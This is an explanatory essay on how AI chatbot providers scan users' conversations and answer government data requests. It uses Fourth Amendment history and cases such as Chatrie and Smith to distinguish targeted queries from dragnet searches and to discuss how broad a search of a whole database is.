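# Targeted Queries and Dragnet Capability in AI Monitoring

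## What targeted queries and dragnets are, and how AI monitoring works

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor how people use them. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, such as planned violence or child abuse material. Employees review some of the flagged conversations, and in serious cases the company closes an account or tells the police. Governments also ask these companies for users' records. Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI monitoring comes from a legal argument, dating to the eighteenth century, about when a search for a particular thing becomes a search through everyone's belongings.

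Suppose an AI company receives two requests. The first is for a suspect's chats from two specific days, which the company can provide by opening one account. The second is for a list of everyone who asked its chatbot about a particular subject. To produce that list, the company has to check all its users' records for the subject, and the list will include people whom nobody had any reason to suspect.

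The request for the suspect's chats is a *targeted query*, which is a search of records limited in advance to a specified person, event or item, for a stated reason. The request for everyone who raised a subject is a *dragnet*, which is a search or collection that takes in many people without individual grounds for suspecting them. *Dragnet capability* is the standing ability to search anyone's records at will. A company that could list everyone who raised a subject has this capability even if nobody asks for such a list or the company refuses every request.

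Real requests are not always easy to classify. Stanford CIS (2026), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, describes an FBI warrant to the company xAI for a suspect's prompts to its chatbot, Grok. The FBI already knew who the suspect was and could specify the account, so this was clearly a targeted query. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data is harder to classify. According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), an undercover agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several dark-web sites for child sexual abuse material. The administrator described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The government then asked OpenAI who had typed the prompts.

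That was a reverse search, a query that uses a place, a search term or a prompt to find the people who match it. Pfefferkorn still thought the warrant was properly scoped, because the text was so specific that it could hardly match more than one account, and the agent already had evidence tying that account's owner to the sites. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who googled a certain street address might catch an arsonist, but it would also catch party guests and the pizza delivery driver. The number of people a query is likely to catch without any reason to suspect them is therefore a better test of whether it is a dragnet than the query's direction.

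OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) comes close to the definition of a targeted query. A request must unambiguously identify the user account or accounts, give a specific time period and state the categories of records sought. Pfefferkorn asked how OpenAI would apply an earlier version of the account rule to a prompt that matched many users, the case in which the rule would be hardest to apply.

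### The legal terms

In American constitutional law, *search* has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, where it covers anyone looking through records. It once meant, roughly, that officials had trespassed on someone's property to get information. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a wiretap, it has also covered government intrusion on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. An intrusion can be a search even if it collects little information or finds nothing. The police in *Katz* had only 18 minutes of recordings.

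The police generally need a *warrant* to search for evidence of a crime. A warrant is an authorisation from a judge or magistrate who is independent of the investigation. The magistrate may issue one only on *probable cause*, meaning sworn facts that give fair reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. The warrant must also meet the requirement of *particularity*, which means it must describe specifically what officers may search and seize. Particularity is a separate requirement from probable cause, so a warrant to search a whole city of a million people would fail even if the police had excellent reason to think that somebody there had committed a murder.

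The *third-party doctrine* is the rule that people lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Applied in full, it would leave chatbot conversations with no constitutional protection, since every word goes to a company. The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to seven days of phone location records, partly because the records were so revealing and partly because phone users do not "share" them in any normal sense. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended that reasoning to two hours of location records held by Google. The majority likened those records to emails and documents that users regard as their own.

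A chat log looks much more like an email than like a cancelled cheque. On that basis, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the government needs a warrant to obtain chat logs. OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses the content of conversations to American police.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only on a legal basis and for a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. The interference must also be *necessary*, meaning that it meets a pressing need that milder means would not, and *proportionate*, meaning that the intrusion is not too great for what it achieves. Neither test requires suspicion of a particular person, so a dragnet can pass both.

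The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), about Britain's bulk interception of communications. The court held that bulk interception can in principle be compatible with the Convention. States have wide latitude to choose the type of interception they need but less to decide which safeguards are adequate, according to 11KBW's *judgment given by Grand Chamber of ECtHR in Big Brother Watch* (2021), a summary from the chambers of the British government's own barrister. The court still ruled against Britain, finding fundamental deficiencies that included the absence of independent authorisation. It considered whether the whole programme's safeguards justified it, whereas an American court testing a warrant for particularity asks how specific that one authorisation was.

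### General warrants and the Fourth Amendment

Particularity came out of a dispute over a political weekly, *The North Briton*. In April 1763 its issue 45 attacked the British government, and Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered his messengers to find its authors, printers and publishers and seize their papers. His order named nobody. It was a *general warrant*, an authorisation that lets the officials who carry it out choose whom or what to search. According to the reference article *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of*, the messengers searched at least five houses, arrested 49 people, most of them innocent, and took thousands of books and papers.

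One of the 49 was Dryden Leach, a printer. *The Original Fourth Amendment* (Donohue, 2016) recounts that the messengers searched Leach's house for six hours and held him for four days, until Halifax concluded that he had not printed the issue. At the home of John Wilkes, the member of Parliament who wrote it, the messengers sent for a locksmith and emptied the drawers into a sack. Both men sued, and separate juries awarded Wilkes £1,000 and Leach £400. When Leach's case reached the Court of King's Bench in 1765, Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, objected that Halifax had left the judging to the messengers, when "the magistrate ought to judge".

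*Entick v. Carrington*, decided the same year, concerned a different defect. Halifax's warrant of November 1762 named John Entick, a writer for another opposition paper, *The Monitor*, but it covered everything he had written or kept. The messengers spent four hours in his house, and nobody was present to separate the relevant papers from the rest. Chief Justice Charles Pratt, later Lord Camden, ruled for Entick, saying that such a power would be "more pernicious to the innocent than useful to the public".

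A search can therefore be general about people, as the *North Briton* warrant was in Wilkes's case, or about things, as the warrant was in Entick's, and fixing one fault does not fix the other. The distinction applies to AI records with little change. A demand for the name of everyone who typed a common phrase would be general about people, while a demand for every conversation a named suspect ever had with a chatbot would be general about things. Even the well-scoped warrant to OpenAI was narrower about the person than about the content, since it also covered details of that user's other conversations.

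In the American colonies, people objected to the general warrants used in customs enforcement. These *writs of assistance* let the bearer enter any house to look for smuggled goods and, as Justia's *Search and seizure* notes, commanded all subjects to help. They had a firmer legal basis than Halifax's warrants. In the King's Bench case *Money v. Leach*, Mansfield listed them among the cases where Parliament had authorised arrests under general warrants. The English judgments therefore gave colonists only limited help, because judges could strike down a general warrant that a minister had invented more easily than one that Parliament had authorised.

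In Boston, according to American Heritage, the customs surveyor Charles Paxton applied for such writs and the lawyer James Otis argued against them. Otis lost, but John Adams, later president, dated the birth of American independence to that hearing. After the break with Britain, the new states banned general warrants in their constitutions, and several ratified the federal Constitution only on condition that it be amended.

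The result was the Fourth Amendment, reprinted in full in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026). It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and requires warrants to have probable cause, an oath, and a particular description of the place to search and the persons or things to seize. Scholars still disagree about how the ban on unreasonable searches relates to the warrant requirements. Akhil Reed Amar argued in 1994 that the text requires searches to be reasonable but does not require a warrant for each. Donohue replies that the founding generation considered a search of a home without a specific warrant unreasonable in itself, unless officers were chasing a known felon. A broad search without a warrant could be lawful on Amar's reading if it were reasonable, but Donohue's reading leaves far less room for such searches.

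The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson sees "rummaging" as the harm that connects these episodes to digital surveillance. Officials who are allowed to look through everything can find material they did not know existed and use it against people they already dislike. Rules about broken doors or forced locks do not address that danger, which is one reason it remains when records are kept in databases instead of desk drawers.

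### From the state to the company

All these rules restrain governments. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the Fourth Amendment's purpose as protection from arbitrary invasions "by governmental officials". A company scanning chats on its own servers needs no warrant, although a court may treat it as an arm of the state if the government is sufficiently involved in the search. Constitutional search law therefore provides concepts for discussing private monitoring but does not determine whether it is legal.

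These concepts also apply to AI monitoring. Halifax's messengers decided whom to arrest because nobody had decided it for them. An AI company writes the *filter*, the rule or model that determines which records in a scanned collection get reported, then runs it and judges the results, all without an outside magistrate. Mansfield's question, applied to the company, is what the filter specifies in advance and how much it leaves to the people who operate it.

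### The stages of AI monitoring

Monitoring starts with *collection*, which determines what can be searched. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion among technology companies, academics and civil-society groups about what AI providers may hold: account details, prompts, whole conversation histories and facts the system has inferred about the user. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software, files and accounts on someone's behalf, can also access private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. *Retention* is the decision about how long to keep this material and in what form. Together with collection, it largely determines dragnet capability before anyone runs a query. A government can demand only what a company has kept, and a record that the company cannot link to a user is of little use for identifying anyone.

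The *automated scan* comes next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools as classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. These tools differ in how precisely they specify what to look for. A hash match looks for one known item, while a classifier for "potential violence" looks for anything that resembles what its makers had in mind. Cases can also begin with user reports, according to OpenAI's notice on content moderation, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*. A review prompted by a complaint about one piece of content has a specific object from the outset.

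In *human review*, trained staff read what the scan has flagged. At OpenAI they also consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, so a single flagged message can lead them to examine much more of a person's history. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* that expert review happens only after a classifier has flagged something. How many people this review affects is disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, which alleges that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If the allegation is true, human review at OpenAI is much broader than the company's description of flagged cases suggests.

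*Action against the account* ranges from a warning to a ban, which may extend to the same person's other accounts. Users can appeal. *Referral* is a company's report of a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases further and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its criteria are deliberately flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Such a referral involves no warrant because the company volunteers the information.

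A system can be general at one of these stages and narrow at another. OpenAI says it scans at scale, reviews what the scan flags and refers the few cases that remain. People might call this a dragnet because of the scan or targeted because of the referrals. A company could also do the opposite, monitoring only a handful of accounts but having staff read every word in them.

*UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021), from the UK Human Rights Blog, explains that the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch* treated bulk interception as a "gradual process" with four stages. The state intercepts and initially retains communications, applies selectors (search terms or identifiers) to them, has analysts examine what the selectors pick out, and then keeps and uses the resulting material. In the court's view, the intrusion on privacy grows with each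 stage.

Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticizes the approach for abandoning a position taken earlier in the same case, that access to stored data is a separate and further interference with privacy. The objection has some force for AI monitoring. If opening a stored conversation is a separate intrusion, someone should have to justify it. A company that treats it as a later stage of an intrusion that began with collection can more easily use its general reasons for running the system to justify reading any particular chat.

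## Particularity: what a query must specify before it is run

Someone who has to justify opening a stored record must say which record they want, and why, before they look at it. American warrant law does this through the particularity requirement, which the U.S. Supreme Court says is meant to keep each search "carefully tailored to its justifications" so that officers do not explore at will. Particularity includes several demands, and a query can meet some of them but not others.

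A query must describe its target, such as an account, a place or an event, and set limits of time and place. It must also give a reason to expect evidence within those limits. Lawyers usually treat this reason as part of probable cause, but it matters to particularity too, because whether a search is too wide depends on its purpose. Two days of records would be narrow for a year-long fraud but wide for a five-minute robbery. The wording should leave little discretion to the people who run the query, because they will make any remaining choices with the records already in front of them.

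These demands were simple to apply when officers sought warrants only for physical things such as stolen goods, because an officer entered a place, found the thing and carried it away. The Stanford law professor Orin Kerr explains in a submission to the Supreme Court, *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), that a request for data has no obvious place or thing, so the Court had to adapt those terms. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), a case about hidden microphones, the Court treated the conversations as the things seized. It called for time limits, an end to the recording once officers had what they sought, and fresh probable cause for any extension.

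In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a container without knowing where the suspects would take it. The Court thought a warrant could still be specific enough if it described the object, the circumstances that led agents to track it and how long the tracking would last. Investigators therefore have to settle these details before a search, even if they do not know where it will lead.

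### The three steps in *Chatrie*

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone. Police learned nothing more, and on 14 June they applied for a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were inside a virtual boundary at a particular time. They addressed it to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. More than 500 million people had turned the service on.

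Google had worked with law enforcement on a three-step procedure for these warrants, which had become common. It received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court set out what happened at each step:

| Step | Area | Period | Users | What police received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circle with a 150-metre radius | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 | Positions, without names |
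| 2 | Anywhere | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 | Movements, without names |
| 3 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 | Names and contact details |

One of the three people was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. A federal grand jury charged him with robbery, and he asked the trial court to exclude the location data. The judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the data because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the result, holding that no search had occurred. The full court then reheard the case and split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

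Step 1 meets the demands of particularity fairly well. It concerned a known event and covered one hour and about 17 acres. The robber's apparent phone call gave police a reason to think he had been carrying a phone, though not that he had Location History switched on. Police had no choices to make, because every phone in the circle during that hour counted. But the circle included the church, so the list could have included people who had gone there for reasons unrelated to the robbery.

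Step 2 added an hour and removed the boundary, so police could follow nine people anywhere for two hours. They already knew from step 1 who had been near the credit union, and now they learned where else those people had gone, including homes, a school and a hospital. Kerr defends step 1 but considers the particularity of step 2 debatable because removing the boundary changed what police could learn.

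### The holding and the third-party doctrine

On 29 June 2026, the Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of five, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority rejected the government's argument that obtaining two hours of records was too little to count as a search, then addressed the third-party doctrine.

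The government said that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google. The records in *Carpenter* came from cell towers, which a phone must contact to make calls, but a phone can work without Location History. Only about a third of Google's account holders had enabled the service. The majority replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not disclose how often Google would record their location or that it might give the records to the government.

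Kagan also answered more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or saving a photo online. In the majority's view, people do not give up constitutional protection by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

That reasoning seems to cover conversations with a chatbot, although the holding concerns only location records. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Google search histories still fell squarely within the third-party doctrine. He also doubted that the majority's restriction to location would last. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) likewise says there is serious doubt about whether the doctrine still applies to digital information.

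Ownership may give chatbot users another argument. Gorsuch would have protected Location History as Chatrie's property, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it and Google had promised to guard it. Kerr accepted that people have rights in files they store online, which he compared to the contents of a rented locker, but he thought this probably did not help Chatrie, because Google generated the location records and users could not add anything of their own to them. Users write their own prompts, so by Kerr's test a prompt looks more like something in a locker than a location record does. The chatbot's replies are a harder case, since the company's software produces them.

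### Who narrows the list

A search can be lawful, so the Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of this one had probable cause and enough particularity. Kagan did point out that the warrant contained little about how to narrow the list. Officers were to "attempt" it by comparing the phones' coordinates with the known time and place of the crime.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that steps 2 and 3 violated the Fourth Amendment. The warrant required police only to try to narrow the list, gave them no criteria for doing so, and let them obtain more data without going back to the magistrate. Jackson's best evidence is that police first asked for the wider movements and account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Only Google's policy protected the ten people who were dropped from the list.

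The government defended the warrant at every step, arguing that police had sought particular information from Google's database, that they had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the robbery, and that the discretion left to officers was reasonable. On this view, police need a reason to connect the crime with the database, while Chatrie wanted them to have a reason for each person whose records they obtained.

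He relied on *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which the Court held that officers with a warrant to search a bar could not search the customers without grounds for suspecting each of them. Kerr answers that *Ybarra* was about physically searching people, and argues that learning which phones were inside the circle is more like walking into the bar and seeing who is there. That comparison works well for step 1, but step 2 is closer to following nine of the customers home.

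Kerr also has doubts about step 2. Jackson wants a magistrate to control each stage, but Kerr questions whether magistrates may manage the execution of a warrant at all, because the Court has generally left the details to the police. He would prefer a single-stage warrant that produced all the location data inside the geofence at once, followed by rules against using what it revealed about innocent people. The police would then not have seen the nine users' movements outside the geofence, but everyone inside it would have had to rely on the police to obey the rules once they had the data.

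Officers do need some freedom over method, but choosing whose movements to examine is not a question of method, and in this case the police could have made that choice in advance. They already knew that the robber had approached from the church and when he had arrived and left. A warrant could have limited step 2 to phones that roughly followed that path, so the police could have supplied what Jackson was asking for.

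Other critics went at least as far. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argued that steps 2 and 3 lacked both probable cause and particularity. In *Rights Groups to Supreme Court*, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that geofence warrants are general warrants and that courts should never allow them.

The link between the crime and the database may have been weaker than anyone argued in court. Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's geofence policy, told Kerr that these warrants rarely succeeded and were little more than "investigative lottery tickets." Kerr therefore thinks Chatrie could have made a serious argument that the police lacked probable cause altogether. Chatrie's arrest does not show that the odds were good, because a defendant can challenge a geofence warrant this way only after it has worked.

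In early December 2026 the Fourth Circuit had not yet ruled and had scheduled oral argument for 9 December, according to Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026). Kerr, who wrote the article, expects the court to disagree with the Fifth Circuit's *Smith* decision, which treats all geofence warrants as unconstitutional, and thinks the case could well return to the Supreme Court. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad.

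Chatrie himself will probably not benefit, because the good-faith exception is likely to keep the evidence admissible. Google can no longer answer such warrants, because it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025. Other companies still hold similar records. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep this data.

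### Searching by keyword

Police use a *keyword warrant* to learn from a search company who searched for a particular term. Like a geofence warrant, it is usually used when police have a crime but no suspect. After an arson attack on a Denver house killed five people in 2020, police asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to several teenagers, including Gavin Seymour.

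In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court found the warrant specific enough about what Google should look for and hand over. The court assumed without deciding that the warrant was defective because police had no grounds to suspect any individual user, but it allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith. It also held that copying Seymour's search history interfered with his possessory interest in it, a holding Gorsuch cited in *Chatrie*.

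*Seymour* shows that a query can meet some of these demands without meeting others. The address and the dates gave the query a clear target and firm limits, and Google's staff had little to decide. The possible defect was that police had no reason to suspect each person in the results. If the law requires such a reason, it rules out nearly every reverse search, because police mostly use them when they have no suspect. Kerr thinks the law does not require it. He cites *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which police knew what had happened but not who had done it, and the Supreme Court allowed a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify protesters.

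The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a different approach in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). Police investigating a rape had asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address around the time of the attack. Google found that someone had looked up the address twice a few hours before the attack, which led police to John Kurtz. The lead opinion concluded that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches because they voluntarily give their search terms to Google. On that reasoning, police do not need a warrant, so the particularity requirement does not apply. In *Chatrie*, decided about six months later, the U.S. Supreme Court made this reasoning harder to defend but did not address search terms.

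In both cases the search term was a private address. Few strangers have reason to look up a particular house, but someone planning to attack it might well do so. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes broader queries, such as asking Google after a poisoning who had searched for fast-acting poisons, or after a murder who had asked how to hide a body. Novelists, students and worried parents search for such things too. Exact wording alone does not make a query narrow, because a warrant could describe a search for "fast-acting poison" as precisely as a search for an address and still catch far more people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

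### Why a prompt can identify one person

The 2025 warrant to OpenAI shows how narrow a reverse search can be. The suspect had shared prompts with the undercover agent. In one, the suspect asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another had produced a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

Many *Star Trek* fans might have asked the question about Sherlock Holmes, but far fewer people would also have asked for the poem. If a service has *N* users, and an unrelated user's records match the query with probability *p*, the query will match *N* × *p* unrelated people on average. Suppose there are 500 million users and one in 100,000 has asked about a certain poison. A search for that topic returns 5,000 people. Now suppose one user in 100,000 has typed one unusual prompt and one in a million has typed another. If the two are independent,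 only one user in 100 billion will have typed both, so the expected number of unrelated matches is 0.005.

These figures are invented, but the gap between the two results is realistic. It explains why Pfefferkorn could consider the OpenAI warrant properly scoped while objecting to searches for a common term. The warrant also had a much stronger link to the evidence, because the suspect had told the agent about the prompts. There was good reason to expect the right account to be among the matches, provided OpenAI had kept the records. A list of people who asked about poison might not include the poisoner, who may never have asked a chatbot anything.

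Even a 300-word passage could match thousands of accounts, because people copy prompts from websites and some apps insert the same block of text into every conversation. Copying also undermines the assumption of independence, since two odd prompts posted on the same page are likely to appear together. A few words that include an unusual name or a spelling mistake may help police more than a whole paragraph.

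A query must also specify the method of matching. A search for an exact string of characters leaves the operator nothing to interpret. If the agent had remembered only the gist of a prompt, OpenAI would have had to search for conversations with a similar meaning, and someone would have had to decide how similar they had to be. A looser threshold raises *p*, perhaps by a large factor. A warrant for "prompts about" a subject that doesn't fix this threshold therefore leaves the most important choice to the company's staff or its software. Jackson found much the same defect at step 2 in *Chatrie*, where the warrant required officers to compare phones with the known facts but didn't define what counted as a match.

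A warrant could deal with some of this uncertainty by giving the exact text and dates of the conversation and requiring the company to report the number of matching accounts before disclosing any names. The police could proceed if there were one match, but if there were 400, they would have to return to the magistrate with something more specific. Google's step 1 partly worked this way. Police first saw a list without names, but they did not then need a magistrate's permission to continue.

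Identifying a user with near certainty does not limit how much of their conversations the police may read. The OpenAI warrant covered details of the user's other conversations, which might have nothing to do with the prompts that identified the account. Even Kerr, who defends geofence warrants, says that a warrant for the contents of unknown accounts raises very different constitutional concerns from one for location records. A conversation can show what someone fears or whom they love, while a location record shows that they were near a place such as a bank.

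### Does "rummaging" still describe the harm?

Ferguson's worry about officials rummaging through records is one reason to require particularity, which makes officials commit to a specific query before they know what the records contain.

One objection is that comparisons with the eighteenth century mislead because they treat these systems as if they contained physical places and things. Chatrie compared the geofence warrant to an order to open every safe-deposit box in a bank because one of them might hold contraband. Opening a box exposes its contents to whoever opens it, but when Google ran its query, no officer saw anything about the millions of phones outside the circle. Kerr argues that a scan searches only what its filter reveals. He also rejects the idea that Google entered a series of separate virtual houses as it went through its database.

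The historical record also doesn't settle who is right. Both Gorsuch and Alito start from the Fourth Amendment's original scope. Gorsuch concludes that location records are a person's "effects", an eighteenth-century term for personal property, and compares Google to a valet handed the keys to a car. Alito compares Google to a travel agency that keeps its own notes on a customer's trips. In his view, an order to produce those notes would not have counted as a search until the late nineteenth century. Both comparisons are plausible, and the choice between them largely decides the case. Just Security welcomes the majority's preference for the Amendment's purpose over what it calls "musty and obscure eighteenth century doctrines".

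Ferguson's argument survives much of this criticism because it rests on what officials are free to do, not on whether a database resembles a house. It fits step 2 of *Chatrie* well, where officers looked at a list of people, chose some of them by unwritten criteria, and then saw where those people had been. It would also fit an investigator who read through a suspect's entire chat history hoping to find something useful. It fits a search for one exact prompt poorly, because the software checks for a match and nobody gets to browse.

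The idea of rummaging is less useful for setting the limits themselves, such as whether a geofence should have a radius of 150 metres or 300, or whether police should see one day of conversations or ten. Those figures have to come from the facts of the crime. Kerr, for example, argues for 150 metres because a robber's accomplices might have been waiting in a car nearby. A magistrate can test that claim against the evidence, and would have good reason to refuse a wider circle if the police could not explain what they expected to find in the extra area.

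## How much is searched when software scans everyone

At step 1 in *Chatrie*, the police saw the positions of 19 phones. To find them, Google's software had to check the records of more than 500 million people. The search was enormous if measured by the *database*, all the records the software checked. It was much smaller if measured by the *filter setting*, which limited the results to phones inside a 150-metre circle during a particular hour. A court could also look only at the *output*, the 19 sets of positions without names.

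American law treats searches differently according to their scale. Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, explains that courts do not oversee something that is not a search, ordinarily require a warrant for a small search, and forbid a limitless one. A government scan of every conversation on a chatbot service could fall into any of these categories, so how a court measures the amount searched can decide the case.

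### The size of the database

In February 2018, a robber attacked a postal driver behind a rural post office in Mississippi and took mail bags containing $60,706. Video from a camera across the street appeared to show him using a phone. Nine months later, postal inspectors still had no suspects, so they obtained a geofence warrant. A jury later convicted three men.

Their appeal produced the broadest ruling against geofence warrants so far. King (2024), in *United States v. Smith*, wrote for a panel of the Fifth Circuit that the search was unconstitutional from its first step. Google could not look up a place directly, so for every geofence warrant it had to search all 592 million accounts with Location History. The inspectors did not know whom they were looking for, or whether the search would find anyone. In the court's view, narrow results did not make a search of all those accounts lawful.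 It held that all geofence warrants, however small the area, are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. The court upheld the convictions because the inspectors had relied on the warrant in good faith.

In a footnote to the opinion, King cites a better reason to worry about large databases than the number of accounts. The law professor Stephen Henderson points out that if police need only show that a group of records contains evidence somewhere, a larger group always makes their case easier. A prosecutor can be almost certain that some customer of a big bank is committing tax fraud, and by that logic could obtain every customer's records. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users must also hold some conversations about planned crimes, so the same logic would justify opening every user's conversations.

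Henderson's prosecutor, however, gets to read everyone's records, whereas the inspectors in *Smith* received only those that matched a place and a time. Henderson makes a good argument against giving officials a whole database just because something in it is bound to be incriminating. But his argument doesn't establish that software searches a record in the same sense when it checks the record and finds no match.

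The database measure also rules out many searches. In *United States v. Sealed*, a court applying *Smith* refused to issue warrants for *tower dumps*, which are lists of the phones that connected to particular cell towers. The government had asked for records covering between ten minutes and one hour at each of nine locations where it suspected a violent street gang of committing crimes. Kerr (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*, had warned that the reasoning in *Smith* would apply to nearly every database query. He also thought it hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court told police to get a warrant for cell-site records. Phone companies keep those records in huge databases, so the instruction would mean very little if no warrant could authorise searching one.

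### The setting of the filter

Kerr first faced this problem in the late 1990s, while working at the Justice Department. Investigators wanted software to pick out the addressing information on messages from one internet address, but the software had to check all the passing traffic to find it. If checking that traffic counted as searching it, even a narrow court order would authorise a mass search of thousands or millions of people. Kerr concluded that the scale of a search had to be judged by what the filter was set to pick out, because otherwise the way the internet happened to be designed would make almost all data collection illegal.

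In his *Chatrie* brief, Kerr applies the same reasoning to Google. He writes that the "size of the database searched is a matter of network design" and has nothing to do with how far anyone's privacy was invaded. If Google had kept a separate file for each county, its software would have checked far fewer accounts, but the police would have received the same 19 sets of positions. Measured by database size, the search would have been much smaller, even though no user would have been better off.

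Kerr's 2026 article proposes that courts count what a scan exposes to human observation, either expressly or by implication. Implication matters when investigators ask, for example, which accounts have discussed HIV treatment with a chatbot. They might receive only an account number, which is meaningless on its own, but anyone who knows the filter setting has learned something intimate about the account's owner. Kerr therefore does not measure a search by its output alone. He also rejects the government's argument that records without names do not count, because investigators can easily link an account to a name. King agrees with him on this point but on few others.

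A list of matches can also imply something about the people who are not on it. A phone outside the circle in *Chatrie* could have been anywhere else on the planet, so the police learned nothing of interest from its absence. But suppose a filter reports every user whose chats suggest support for the governing party, and half of all users match. Officials would learn nearly as much about the people it left out. Kerr's test can handle this case if a court looks at the filter setting instead of only counting the matches.

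Kerr lists artificial intelligence queries, geofences, keyword searches and tower dumps as applications of his test. For a language model, the result of the test depends on the question an official asks. An official might ask a model to summarise what one person has been afraid of over three years of conversations. The one-paragraph summary would expose more than most house searches do, even if nobody opened the conversations. If the official instead asked which account someone had used to type one exact sentence, the model could go through a billion conversations and expose almost nothing about anyone else.

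This result depends on the model reporting only a yes or no answer. "A digital filter is dumb," Kerr writes, comparing it to a key that either fits a lock or doesn't, and shows nobody what is behind the door. A geofence query works like that, but a language model processes the whole text and can describe anything in it. If the system keeps only the yes or no, an unflagged conversation stays as private as a phone outside the geofence. If it also stores a risk score or a written reason for every conversation, staff can later learn something about people it never flagged.

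The comparison with a key illustrates a broader complaint about Kerr's method. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that he relies largely on analogies with the pre-digital world and offers no account of the value that the Fourth Amendment protects. Such analogies help when a new technology resembles the older thing, but they help less with a filter that, unlike a key, can also describe the contents of what it scans.

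The U.S. Supreme Court did not choose between Kerr and the Fifth Circuit in *Chatrie*. But the majority thought even two hours of records deserved protection, partly because officials could choose those hours from a record of all a person's movements. A large database can therefore be a reason to call something a search, even if it does not determine how large the search was.

### Scans that reveal only contraband

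Kerr's view that a non-match is not a search draws on cases about drug detection. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents took a traveller's luggage at a New York airport and had a trained dog sniff it. The Supreme Court held the sniff was not a search, because the bag stayed closed and the dog could reveal only whether it contained drugs. The Court still ruled against the agents, because they had kept the luggage too long, for 90 minutes. A year later, in *United States v. Jacobsen*, the Court applied the same reasoning about searches to a chemical test that could show only whether a white powder was cocaine.

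*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended the idea to a traffic stop. While one state trooper wrote a speeding ticket, another walked a dog around the car, and the dog alerted to marijuana in the boot. The Court held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a technique that reveals only contraband does not violate any legitimate privacy interest. It distinguished the dog sniff from the use of a thermal imager on a house, which can also detect lawful activity such as someone taking a bath.

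Software might qualify for the same treatment. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a 2014 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws four conditions from these cases. The algorithm must get its data without intruding into a constitutionally protected area, recognise only illegal activity, and have a low rate of false positives. No human may see private information until an alert has established probable cause. A government could then scan very widely without suspecting anyone and still learn only about crimes.

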